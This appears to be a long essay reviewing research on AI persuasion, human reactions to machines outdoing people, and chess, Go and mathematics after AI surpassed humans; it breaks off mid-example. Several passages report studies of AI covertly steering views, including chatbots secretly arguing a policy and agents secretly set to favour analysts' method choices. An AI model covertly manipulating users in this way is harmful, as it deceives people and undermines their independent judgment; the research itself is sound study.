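Machines that are skilled with words can use them to influence what people think and do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views on British policies by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21 pence.

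AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers held it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and people were poor at noticing false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that AI could substantially strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. When participants wrote mock social media posts afterwards, arguments against the conspiracy had a large effect on what they wrote, while arguments for it had little. This is encouraging because false beliefs do less damage if people don't pass them on.

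A field experiment had very different results. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

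Exposure is probably a better explanation for the gap than secrecy. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, found that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not noticeably weaken its effect, but stopping it from using facts and counterarguments did. The secret persuader had to wait for users to bring up the policy, while the open one had a whole conversation about it. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, who were paid, typically talked to the persuader for 14 minutes, long enough for it to make dozens of claims.

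The fading of AI's effect over time may also contribute. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. An argument from the first week of an eight-week experiment has time to wear off, while researchers usually measure the effect of a single conversation as soon as it ends.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that AI is changing minds on a large scale outside experiments, even though every political campaign can use it. Both points make it less likely that people will be unable to resist AI persuasion. But a company whose chatbot nudged all its users in the same direction could decide a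 close election by shifting the vote by 1 point.

Hidden influence can be much stronger when people rely on AI to do the task. In an experiment by Anthropic, described in Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate a fictional farming programme. At four points they had to choose between two defensible methods, and the researchers had secretly set each agent to favour one, chosen at random. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When the agent disagreed with a view they already held, they switched in 60% of cases, compared with 6% when it agreed. Only 15% acknowledged borrowing its arguments.

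Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so everyday influence may be weaker. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports a similar result from a study of about 2,500 people who wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with help from a biased AI. Their views moved towards the AI's position, and warning them about the bias didn't help. In both cases the AI was helping with the work while people formed or expressed their opinions. If machines come to shape culture, they may do so more through this kind of help than through propaganda.

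### Could human culture flourish and still become marginal?

Kulveit and colleagues think people could make more and better art than ever while losing their influence over culture as a whole. AI would make most entertainment and teaching material, and would choose and interpret much of the rest. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America today. Many Indigenous artists use modern tools to make elaborate traditional work and reach wider audiences, yet their cultures have little influence in the countries around them.

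The comparison shows that a culture can be lively and marginal at once, but it makes such a culture look too secure. In Canada's 2021 census, about 237,000 Indigenous people could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language, 4% fewer than in 2016. An art form can gain an audience while the language it developed alongside loses speakers. Indigenous cultures also became marginal through conquest and through schools that punished children for speaking their own languages, so their history can't show whether people would abandon human culture by choice.

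Iceland may be a closer parallel. It publishes more books per person than almost any other country, and nobody has banned Icelandic. But young Icelanders use English for much of their time online, and linguists worry about the future of the language. A culture can weaken simply because a much larger one offers more to watch.

Machine-made work is currently plentiful but marginal. On Deezer, for example, AI-generated tracks are a large share of new uploads yet get hardly any plays. However, recommendation software already selects much of what people hear, so they could keep listening almost entirely to human musicians while having less and less say in which ones become popular.

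Kulveit and colleagues don't think this outcome is obviously bad in itself. They worry that people would be less able to resist addictive entertainment or harmful ideologies. In their extreme case, absolute disempowerment, machines would make culture mainly for other machines, and people could neither understand nor benefit from it. There is currently no evidence of anything close to that.

### Do audiences want human authors?

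Human culture may keep its place partly because people care who made a work of art. A poem about grief may move a reader less if nobody grieved. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, asked 201 people to rate pictures by humans and by AI without telling them which were which. Participants gave the AI pictures an average of 59 out of 100 and the human ones 47, and they couldn't tell the two apart. But the more strongly they believed a picture came from AI, the less they liked it. The averages depend on which pictures the researchers chose, so they don't show that AI makes better art.

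Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found much the same with poetry in 2024. Non-expert readers preferred ChatGPT's imitations of famous poets to the poets' own work, but gave lower ratings to poems they were told came from AI.

The preference is much weaker for information and argument. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, even though most participants believed the labels. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, also by Hedrih, describes a German experiment in which 774 people read short texts about nutrition. The label made no significant difference to how they rated the texts, but only about 42% of those who saw it remembered that the text had named a source. Stanford GSB's *AI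 Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to opposing political arguments when they thought AI had written them.

So a preference for human authors may protect novelists and painters much better than people who write leaflets or news summaries. Even in the arts, people's survey answers may not match what they choose to spend time on. Deezer's low listening figures for machine-made music may not mean that audiences avoid it, since the company leaves fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and most new songs by unknown human musicians find few listeners too.

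In the summer of 2025, a band called the Velvet Sundown attracted about a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its creators admitted they had made the music with AI. Later that year, Deezer and the polling company Ipsos played music to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% of them couldn't tell the AI tracks from the human ones. Listeners who prefer human musicians can only choose them if someone says which musicians are human, and for now streaming services largely decide whether listeners are told.

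## How do people react when a machine matches or beats humans?

People who like a picture less once they believe AI made it may be protecting their opinion of humans. According to social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979, people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. Almost any group can have this effect. In one of Tajfel's experiments, people gave more money to strangers in their own group even though a coin toss had decided the groups.

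When a group compares badly with another, its members can leave, try harder to win, or change the comparison. Tajfel and Turner called the last response social creativity. Members might compare a different quality, decide that the old one doesn't matter, or find a weaker rival. In the 1960s, the French psychologist Gérard Lemaine had groups of children compete to build the best hut and gave one group worse materials. The children in that group planted a garden around their hut and argued that the garden should count.

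People can't leave the human species, and in chess or Go they can no longer beat machines by trying harder. Social identity theory therefore predicts that they will look for something else that humans do better.

### What do people think makes humans special?

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, found that the defeat threatened people's view of humans as rational and refined. In three further studies, participants prompted to compare humans with machines were more inclined than a control group to call qualities such as emotional responsiveness uniquely human, or to rate humans above machines on them. Another study found that people valued such qualities more when they felt humans had lost their distinctiveness in reasoning.

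One match may have had such an effect because people read more into a machine's performance than into a person's. Schulman, Bigman and Ferguson presented six studies of this, with 2,744 participants in total, at a June 2026 conference (EASP, *Social Psychology in the Age of AI*, conference programme, 2026). People expected an AI system's results to vary less than a human's, so the same improvement or decline changed their opinion of the AI more. This difference disappeared when the researchers gave participants the same information about how much the AI's and the human's results varied.

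Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran five studies with 5,111 participants for *The AI Effect* (2023). They divided human traits into those that people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those that people think it lacks, such as humour, beliefs and a personality. Other participants read an article about either advances in AI or an unrelated topic, such as trees, and then rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the traits that people think AI lacks. Merely mentioning AI advances had the same effect. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin add that participants did not lower their ratings of the shared traits and still thought logic was part of being human.

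*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports a different result from three experiments with 920 people. Participants who saw robots as having more agency (the capacity to plan and act on purpose) considered it less important to being human. Social identity theory can accommodate both results because it allows a group either to find a new strength or to play down a lost one. But this flexibility makes the theory hard to refute, and the theory doesn't specify when to expect each response.

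Comparison with machines can also make people appreciate human work more. In an experiment for *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 789 people rated the same two paintings for creativity. Some believed humans had made both, while others believed AI had made one. The results suggest that a human painting can seem more creative next to one that viewers attribute to AI.

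Social creativity only works while there is something left that machines can't do. Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. Their list of traits that machines lack included humour and personality, but many people who use chatbots today would say chatbots have both. Santoro and Monin ask whether people will keep finding new distinctions or get used to having a lot in common with machines.

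### Do humanlike machines make people seem less human?

Many of the qualities that people fall back on are emotional, and developers are building machines that seem to have emotions. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) studied how such machines affect people's view of one another. They expected people who see a mind in a machine to put machines and humans in roughly the same category. People still think a machine has less of a mind than a person does, so their opinion of humans would move down towards their opinion of the machine. They call this assimilation-induced dehumanization, where dehumanization means seeing less capacity for thought or feeling in other people.

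In their first experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. All the participants then judged three proposals for treating workers: replacing factory meals with shakes, housing staff in tiny capsule rooms and tracking warehouse workers' every movement with a wristband. Support averaged 3.04 out of 7 among those who had watched the dancing and 2.64 among those who had watched the parkour. The difference is 0.38 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which means a random person from the dancing group would be more supportive than a random person from the parkour group about 61% of the time. Most people in both groups still disliked the proposals.

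The effect seems to depend on whether a machine appears to feel, rather than whether it appears to think. In another experiment, 651 people read about an AI therapist that responds to emotions, a program that makes medical diagnoses or a simple tool for analysing surveys. Those who read about the therapist dehumanized other people slightly more than those who read about the survey tool (d = 0.21). Reading about the diagnostic program made no significant difference, even though participants thought it was better at planning and reasoning than the survey tool.

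Kim and McGill also tested a choice with real consequences. They had 280 people read an article claiming either that AI could now "feel" people's emotions or that it could not. On a scale from 0 for a mere object to 100 for a fully developed human, those who read that AI could feel emotions rated the average person at 78, while those who read that it could not gave a rating of 83. Everyone then read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card to receive if they won a draw. In the group told that AI could feel emotions, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% in the other group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 28 tries, so the result needs repeating.

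The effect reversed when the robot had superhuman abilities. In an experiment with 451 people, some read that Atlas could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Watching the robot dance raised dehumanization from 2.99 to 3.32 out of 7 among participants who read about the ordinary robot, but lowered it from 3.16 to 2.83 among those who read about the superhuman one. Kim and McGill suggest that a machine so unlike people makes the line between humans and machines clearer, so people seem more human by contrast.

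This finding offers only limited reassurance about a world in which machines far outdo people, because the superhuman ability was eyesight, and fewer people take pride in their eyesight than in their intelligence. The diagnostic program comes closer to intellectual superiority, but Kim and McGill presented it as highly intelligent rather than superhuman. Their experiments therefore don't show how people would see one another alongside a machine that was both warm and far cleverer than they are.

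Participants' treatment of others was not just a reaction to feeling threatened. The two videos were equally unthreatening in a pretest, and controlling for perceived threat did not change the results of the eyesight experiment. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) found that describing AI as autonomous made it seem more threatening than describing it as sentient (able to feel). A machine that seems to feel may therefore change how people see each other without frightening them.

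Language models could have a similar effect by changing how people think the mind works. *LLMorphism* (2026) gives that name to the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model, for instance that people speak by predicting the next word. The paper predicts that people who hold this belief more strongly will see workers as more replaceable and human expertise as less distinctive. Researchers have not yet tested these predictions.

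### Does a common rival unite people?

Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat. Social identity theory supports a version of this idea, because people who start to think of themselves as members of a larger group tend to treat its other members better. Machines might make people think of themselves as humans first.

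*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies on this question, with about 3,300 people. In one, 729 participants imagined being the treasurer of a future community and shared out bonuses that averaged $100. On average, they gave Black workers $4.67 less than white workers when all the workers were human, and $1.29 less when some were robots.

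Another experiment asked 599 people how they would feel about an immigrant, or someone of a different race, religion or sexual orientation, as their doctor, boss, politician, military commander or child's spouse. Participants who also had to rate a humanoid robot for these roles scored the human groups nearly 8 points higher out of 100 than those who did not. Some of this difference may come from how people use the rating scale, since almost any person may seem more acceptable when compared with a robot. But 323 other people only read an article saying either that robots were taking over jobs or that robots were a fad. Those who read that robots were taking over jobs showed slightly less prejudice, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

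Across the six studies, the average effect was 0.26 standard deviations. Jackson and colleagues attribute it to panhumanism, a feeling of closeness to all other humans. In their last experiment, 607 people read either a text about robots that might marry people and run for office or a neutral text. Those who read about robots felt closer to humanity and rated other groups more favourably. But in a similar experiment with 583 people, thinking about robots increased panhumanism without reducing prejudice overall.

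Their one purely correlational study is weaker evidence. Among 181 people, those who were more anxious about robots were less prejudiced against other groups of humans. Some people tend to give high ratings in general, so the researchers subtracted each person's average answer before their main analysis. That step can itself produce a negative correlation, because anyone who rates robots above their own average must rate something else below it.

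For *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, Wang and Peng (2023) surveyed people in China in 2020 and 2021. Among 806 of them, those with more hands-on experience of AI that requires some understanding of how it works identified more with humankind (a correlation of 0.30). The link remained among 981 others after the researchers controlled for education, age, gender and the belief that AI would take nearly all jobs. Frequent use of AI products showed no such link, and in the second survey frequent users identified slightly less with humankind. This difference matters because most people who use chatbots have little idea how they work. These findings are correlations, so perhaps people who already feel close to the rest of humanity are more curious about new technology.

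Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz's *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020) covers 12 studies and 31,581 people. In seven of the studies, which used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, people who worried more about automation had more negative attitudes towards immigrants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, the link held after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and for worries about other threats to jobs, such as inflation and offshoring. In a final experiment, participants decided whom a company should lay off to cut costs. They laid off a larger share of the immigrants when the company was automating than when it was restructuring.

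Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found that two kinds of perceived threat from immigrants helped explain the link between concern about automation and negative views of immigrants. A realistic threat concerns jobs and money, while a symbolic threat concerns a group's values, identity and rank. In *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Gray, Yam and colleagues apply the same distinction to the threat of being replaced by machines.

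Both sets of findings could be right, because the participants faced different situations. In the treasurer experiment, everyone had a job and the robots were neighbours. In the layoff experiment, machines had made jobs scarce, and participants had to choose which people would lose theirs. People can become more aware of what they share when machines are just a different kind of being, but turn against each other when machines leave them with fewer resources. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues expect humanoid robots to bring people together more than self-checkout tills do, because people see the tills as an economic change rather than a group of outsiders.

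Their own data from 37 countries support the pessimistic view in the long run. Prejudice grew more in the countries that had automated fastest over 42 years, and rising unemployment explained part of this. They suggest that people who don't realise automation caused job losses may blame foreigners instead. But information alone may not help much. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which political scientist Baobao Zhang told people that automation was the greater risk to jobs. This did not change their views on immigration or trade.

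Feeling threatened by machines can also make people more willing to accept inequality. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity* reports on three experiments that tested this, the first with 270 Chinese participants. A researcher named Yu told the site that such threats can reduce people's sense of control and make them prefer a more hierarchical society, but that the effect is weaker when people think society can manage robots well.

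AI can unite people only if they also see the machines as the rival, but governments often present AI as a race against other countries. At the June conference, Veitch, Claessens and Everett reported on four studies of such talk in the United States, Britain and Australia. Among 762 people, warnings about a rival group developing AI did not increase explicit support for deregulating it. Among 595 others, however, the warnings made people more willing to accept leaders revoking safety rules. The warnings made another group of humans seem more threatening, the reverse of what Reagan hoped for.

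A society could become more hostile to AI without becoming more hostile to foreigners. EASP's programme includes five studies by Ladak and colleagues, with 2,129 participants, on "substratism", the tendency to give AI less moral concern because it is not biological. Substratism was only weakly related, or unrelated, to prejudice against groups of people.

### Is it worse to lose to a machine or to a person?

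Most of these experiments concern humans as a group, but losing a job affects a person individually. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that people generally prefer that another person, rather than a robot, replace a worker, but prefer the robot when they think about losing their own job. BetaNews reports that people feel worse when a person replaces them.

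Granulo and colleagues attribute the reversal to self-threat, meaning damage to a person's view of themselves as capable and worthwhile. Losing a job to a colleague does more of this damage than losing it to a robot, because the colleague is much like the person who lost it. Similarly, a warehouse worker may mind that a colleague can lift more, but hardly minds that a forklift can. However, people saw replacement by a robot as a greater threat to their economic future.

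People's reactions also depend on the kind of work. *Botsourcing and Outsourcing* (Waytz and Norton, 2014) reports six experiments in which people were more uncomfortable about losing jobs to robots when the jobs required emotion than when they required thinking. This fits with the evidence that people treat feeling as the more human quality. It also suggests that in 2014 many people could accept being outperformed at calculation, which machines had long done better.

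People can take comfort in losing to a robot only if they see it as too different from themselves to compare. That view may be changing now that AI systems write, advise and answer questions in ordinary language. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking for help and others imagined being offered it unasked, with the help coming from either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

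Asking ChatGPT for help was more threatening than asking Taylor (average scores of 2.37 and 1.83, about half a standard deviation apart). Unrequested offers were more threatening than either, averaging 2.70 from ChatGPT and 2.83 from Taylor, a difference too small to count as real. A second experiment, with 571 workers, compared an assistant that waited for a request, one that asked permission before helping, and one that drafted the presentation without asking. The last two were both more threatening than the first, and the one that asked permission was not significantly less threatening than the one that didn't.

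This seems to contradict Granulo and colleagues, since here the machine damaged people's self-image more than a person did. Harari and Amir suggest that favours between colleagues feel normal because the person who gets help today can return it later, whereas nobody expects to help ChatGPT in return. That would explain why the machine was more threatening only when people had asked for help. It would not apply to a colleague who takes someone's job, since that is not a favour. The threat was also mild, as average scores were low in every group. But Harari and Amir cite Diebel and colleagues (2024), who found that unrequested AI help can lower people's confidence in their competence, especially when the AI is very knowledgeable. If so, the threat may grow as models improve.

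### How well do these findings apply to today's AI?

Few direct replications use current models. Cha and colleagues, Granulo and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues all published before ChatGPT, and Wang and Peng had finished their main surveys by early 2021. Jackson and colleagues' control article said that robots would never be able to do most human jobs. People would be much harder to convince of that now, so anyone repeating the experiment would need a different comparison. The results from the June conference are more recent, but they mostly concern attitudes to AI, not how people feel about humans losing their lead.

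The experiments were also short. Participants typically watched a video or read an article, then answered some questions. Effects like these can fade, as AI's effect on political opinions had by the time Hackenburg and colleagues followed up. But people who work with AI are reminded of its abilities every day, which could make the effects build up or make people stop noticing. An experiment that lasts a few minutes can't distinguish between these possibilities.

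Most of the evidence comes from people's answers to questions about feelings or imagined situations. The gift cards were a rare exception, but they involved only a chance of winning $25. People who say that emotions are what make us human may still choose a cheap chatbot over an expensive therapist. Most participants also came from online panels in a few countries, and reactions may vary between cultures. Wang and Peng found that the correlation between AI experience and identification with humankind was 0.36 among 90 Chinese participants and 0.71 among 87 Westerners.

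Unlike most participants, professional Go players have lost to a machine at something they had spent their lives practising, and they have now lived with stronger machines for a decade.

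## What happened in the fields where machines have already won?

Chess players have lived with stronger machines longer than Go players have, and mathematicians had to start doing so in 2026. The three groups have fared very differently.

### Chess after Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. His successor, Vladimir Kramnik, lost 4–2 in 2006 to Deep Fritz, which ran on an ordinary computer, and no world champion has played a serious match against a top program since. By 2009 a phone could play at grandmaster level.

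People kept playing chess. Chess.com, the largest chess site, opened in 2007 and announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022 and its 200 millionth in 2025. Those figures count registered accounts, and many people sign up and leave, but more than 10 million people used the site on a single day in January 2023. The boom came with the pandemic, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and live streaming, and had little to do with Deep Blue. Chess programs probably helped, because broadcasters show a program's running estimate of who is winning, which lets beginners follow a game between grandmasters, and anyone can have their own games analysed for free.

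Prize money has not grown in the same way. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, while Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for $2.5 million in 2024, about a third as much after inflation. The 1990 prize was unusually large, and a long split over the world title put sponsors off soon afterwards, so it would be wrong to blame machines for the drop. Some money has come from new sources, such as the $1.5 million chess event at the 2025 Esports World Cup, and several top players earn well from streaming.

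Cheating is the clearest harm. In 2019 officials at a tournament in Strasbourg caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet. Online, where nobody watches the players, Chess.com banned 5,000 to 6,000 accounts a month for cheating in 2019 and almost 17,000 in August 2020, the *Guardian* reported.

Suspicion of computer cheating harms chess separately from the cheating itself. In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann, withdrew from the tournament and later said he believed Niemann had cheated more than Niemann had admitted. Niemann confessed to cheating online when he was younger but denied cheating in that game, and nobody has found evidence that he did. An astonishing move, which before 1997 earned a player admiration, can now also make people suspect that the player had a computer's help.

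### Go after AlphaGo

Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in November 2019, aged 36, three and a half years after he lost to AlphaGo. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He was also in a dispute with the Korean Go association over membership fees. But he gave the same reason again in 2024, when he told the *New York Times* that he could no longer enjoy the game, which he had learned as a kind of art. Kasparov kept playing chess after his own defeat by a machine and stayed at the top of the world rankings until he retired in 2005.

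The Go professionals who kept playing got better. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning compared with the program's choice. The quality of play hardly changed for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo's victories. Players also left known sequences more often, and their new moves were better than new moves had been before AlphaGo.

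Watching AlphaGo win was probably not enough to make human players better. DeepMind published some of AlphaGo's games but never released the program. The writer Henrik Karlsson pointed out in a 2023 essay that players improved only about 18 months later, after volunteers had released Leela Zero, a similar open-source program, and then a tool that displayed its analysis. Players could now try alternatives to see why a move was bad. In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues compared 749,190 professional moves from before and after the public release of such a program. Players made fewer and smaller mistakes after the release, especially early in the game, and younger players improved more than older ones.

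So players improved after machines overtook them, though they did not necessarily enjoy it. Lee complained that the creativity people used to admire had largely gone, and a program may have suggested even a sequence that is new in the records.

Professional Go still exists in 2026, with stars and sponsors. By the start of the year, Shin Jin-seo had led the Korean rankings for six years, and fans call him "Shintelligence" because he plays so much like a program. In 2023 he won about 1.48 billion won (over $1 million), slightly more than Lee's best year. But fewer people are taking up the game. In 2025 Myongji University stopped admitting students to South Korea's only Go studies department. The number of players in Japan has been falling since the 1980s, so AlphaGo can't have started the decline. AI has also enabled cheating, and in 2025 the Chinese authorities banned a professional, Qin Siyue,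 for eight years for using it on a phone during a national tournament.

### Mathematics in 2026

In 2023, leading AI models struggled with arithmetic, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. In July an Anthropic mathematician announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions.

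On 8 September OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’* in The Indian Express reports that the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 families of results on 6 October and later withdrew three. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Zvi noted in *AI #196*, followed in November.

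Even experts can fail to foresee AI's progress in mathematics a few months ahead. In The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (February 2026), Martin Hairer told a worried high school student that mathematics was quite safe. Hairer, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. In September he signed a declaration that AI could solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics.

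### What do young mathematicians think?

In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, from the mathematics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put the question to people who do not yet have a permanent job. They received answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, who hold temporary research posts after a doctorate.

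Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said the probability that they would continue in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge gives more figures from the survey's charts:

| Topic | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job (one that can become permanent) | 76% harder | 7% easier |
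| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Eighty-six people chose "very unhappy" when asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they had worked on, and six chose "very happy". According to the Indian news channel Aaj Tak, 69% were seriously worried that research money would move from universities to AI companies, and 59% were seriously worried that mathematics might not be a rewarding career in ten years.

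These figures cover only the people who answered, who may be gloomier than their colleagues. Brandenberger and colleagues asked friends at other universities to forward the form, which also spread by word of mouth and in conference group chats, so the response rate is unknown. Most respondents were in the United States. The survey opened nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, when emotions were strong, and nearly everyone replied before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn against generalising from it.

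The question about staying in the field also didn't name AI as the cause, although the question before it did. Some of the young mathematicians may have been leaving because of other troubles in American science. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (2026) reports on a March 2025 survey of young biomedical researchers, which followed government moves against science funding and foreign students. Of those who had thought they were likely to have an academic career, a third no longer thought so. But biomedical cuts from 2025 don't explain why 77% of mathematicians said AI had made them less motivated, so that finding is the stronger evidence.

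In their written comments, several explained that they feared someone would use AI to solve their problem before they did. One had dropped at least two projects for this reason, and others had stopped talking about unfinished work. One respondent's laboratory had chosen to work on a problem largely without AI. A visiting student heard about the problem, got a proof from a model and sent it to the head of the laboratory.

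Other comments were about status. One respondent felt demoted from collaborator to checking machine after professors had several times handed them an AI-generated proof to check. Another asked how a hiring committee would know that a young mathematician was clever if AI could reproduce their papers. Senior researchers don't have this problem, since they proved themselves before AI could do the work. Baker (2026), an established mathematician, writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research* that AI is a fantastic tool for him "at this stage in my career", and that mathematicians must protect what could otherwise be lost for good.

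A few young respondents were calm. One said that pushing the frontier had been exciting, but that they mainly wanted to know the answer. Another found it inconsistent to call mathematics beautiful and then quit because a machine does it better. Several who disliked what was happening said AI had made them faster. One reported getting more done than ever but becoming much more pessimistic, because AI might soon overtake them at the remaining tasks too. Go players also improved with the machine's help without necessarily enjoying the game more.

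### Is solving problems the point?

Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. By 16 September it had more than 7,200 signatures. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems and may speed up real understanding, but they object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark.

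The medallists argue that mathematicians want to understand shapes, numbers and natural phenomena, and use famous problems as landmarks because they can't measure understanding directly. When only people could solve these problems, a solution was a reliable sign that someone had found a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until a student could learn it from a textbook. Solving problems is therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. AI weakens the link, because a company can now produce a correct answer without anyone understanding more. The medallists fear that if answers arrive faster than people can absorb them, mathematicians will stop developing ideas and passing them on.

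The same applies to training, where supervisors often give students a problem to develop their skills rather than because anyone needs the answer. In *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*, Mint recounts Tao's example of Stadlmann, a young mathematician who published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers days before several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. Tao was relieved that she had published first. In Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, compares using AI to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

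Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, expects these objections to seem less convincing over time. His reply appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof that runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He also notes that finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody mourns it now that satellites do the job. He thinks that if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is a discovery rather than a loss.

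The longitude example works for people who use mathematics, such as a ship's captain who wants to know where the ship is and doesn't mind who worked out the method. It works less well for the people the medallists worry about, who are learning to do research. The example of the finite simple groups also supports the opposite view. Mathematicians accept that no single person understands the whole original proof, but a small group of ageing specialists has spent decades writing a shorter, clearer one, partly because they fear that nobody will understand the original after they die.

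M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich whose reply appears beside Nguyen's, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they should have used their authority to change how mathematicians judge one another. Universities and journals have rewarded published results for decades. It would be strange, he writes, to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. This is the best of the criticisms, because the young researchers' fears depend on how they are judged. Being beaten to a result would hurt them much less if hiring committees cared less about who came first.

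Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, also declined to sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, begins with his attempt, at about 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two cubes can't add up to a cube and that the same holds for every higher power. He started with cubes, unaware that Leonhard Euler had dealt with them more than 200 years earlier. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and noticed a rule. If you start with the nth powers and keep taking differences, you eventually reach the same number, n!, over and over (n! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n). For cubes that number is 6:

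| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | |
| Second differences | 12 | 18 | 24 | | |
| Third differences | 6 | 6 | | | |

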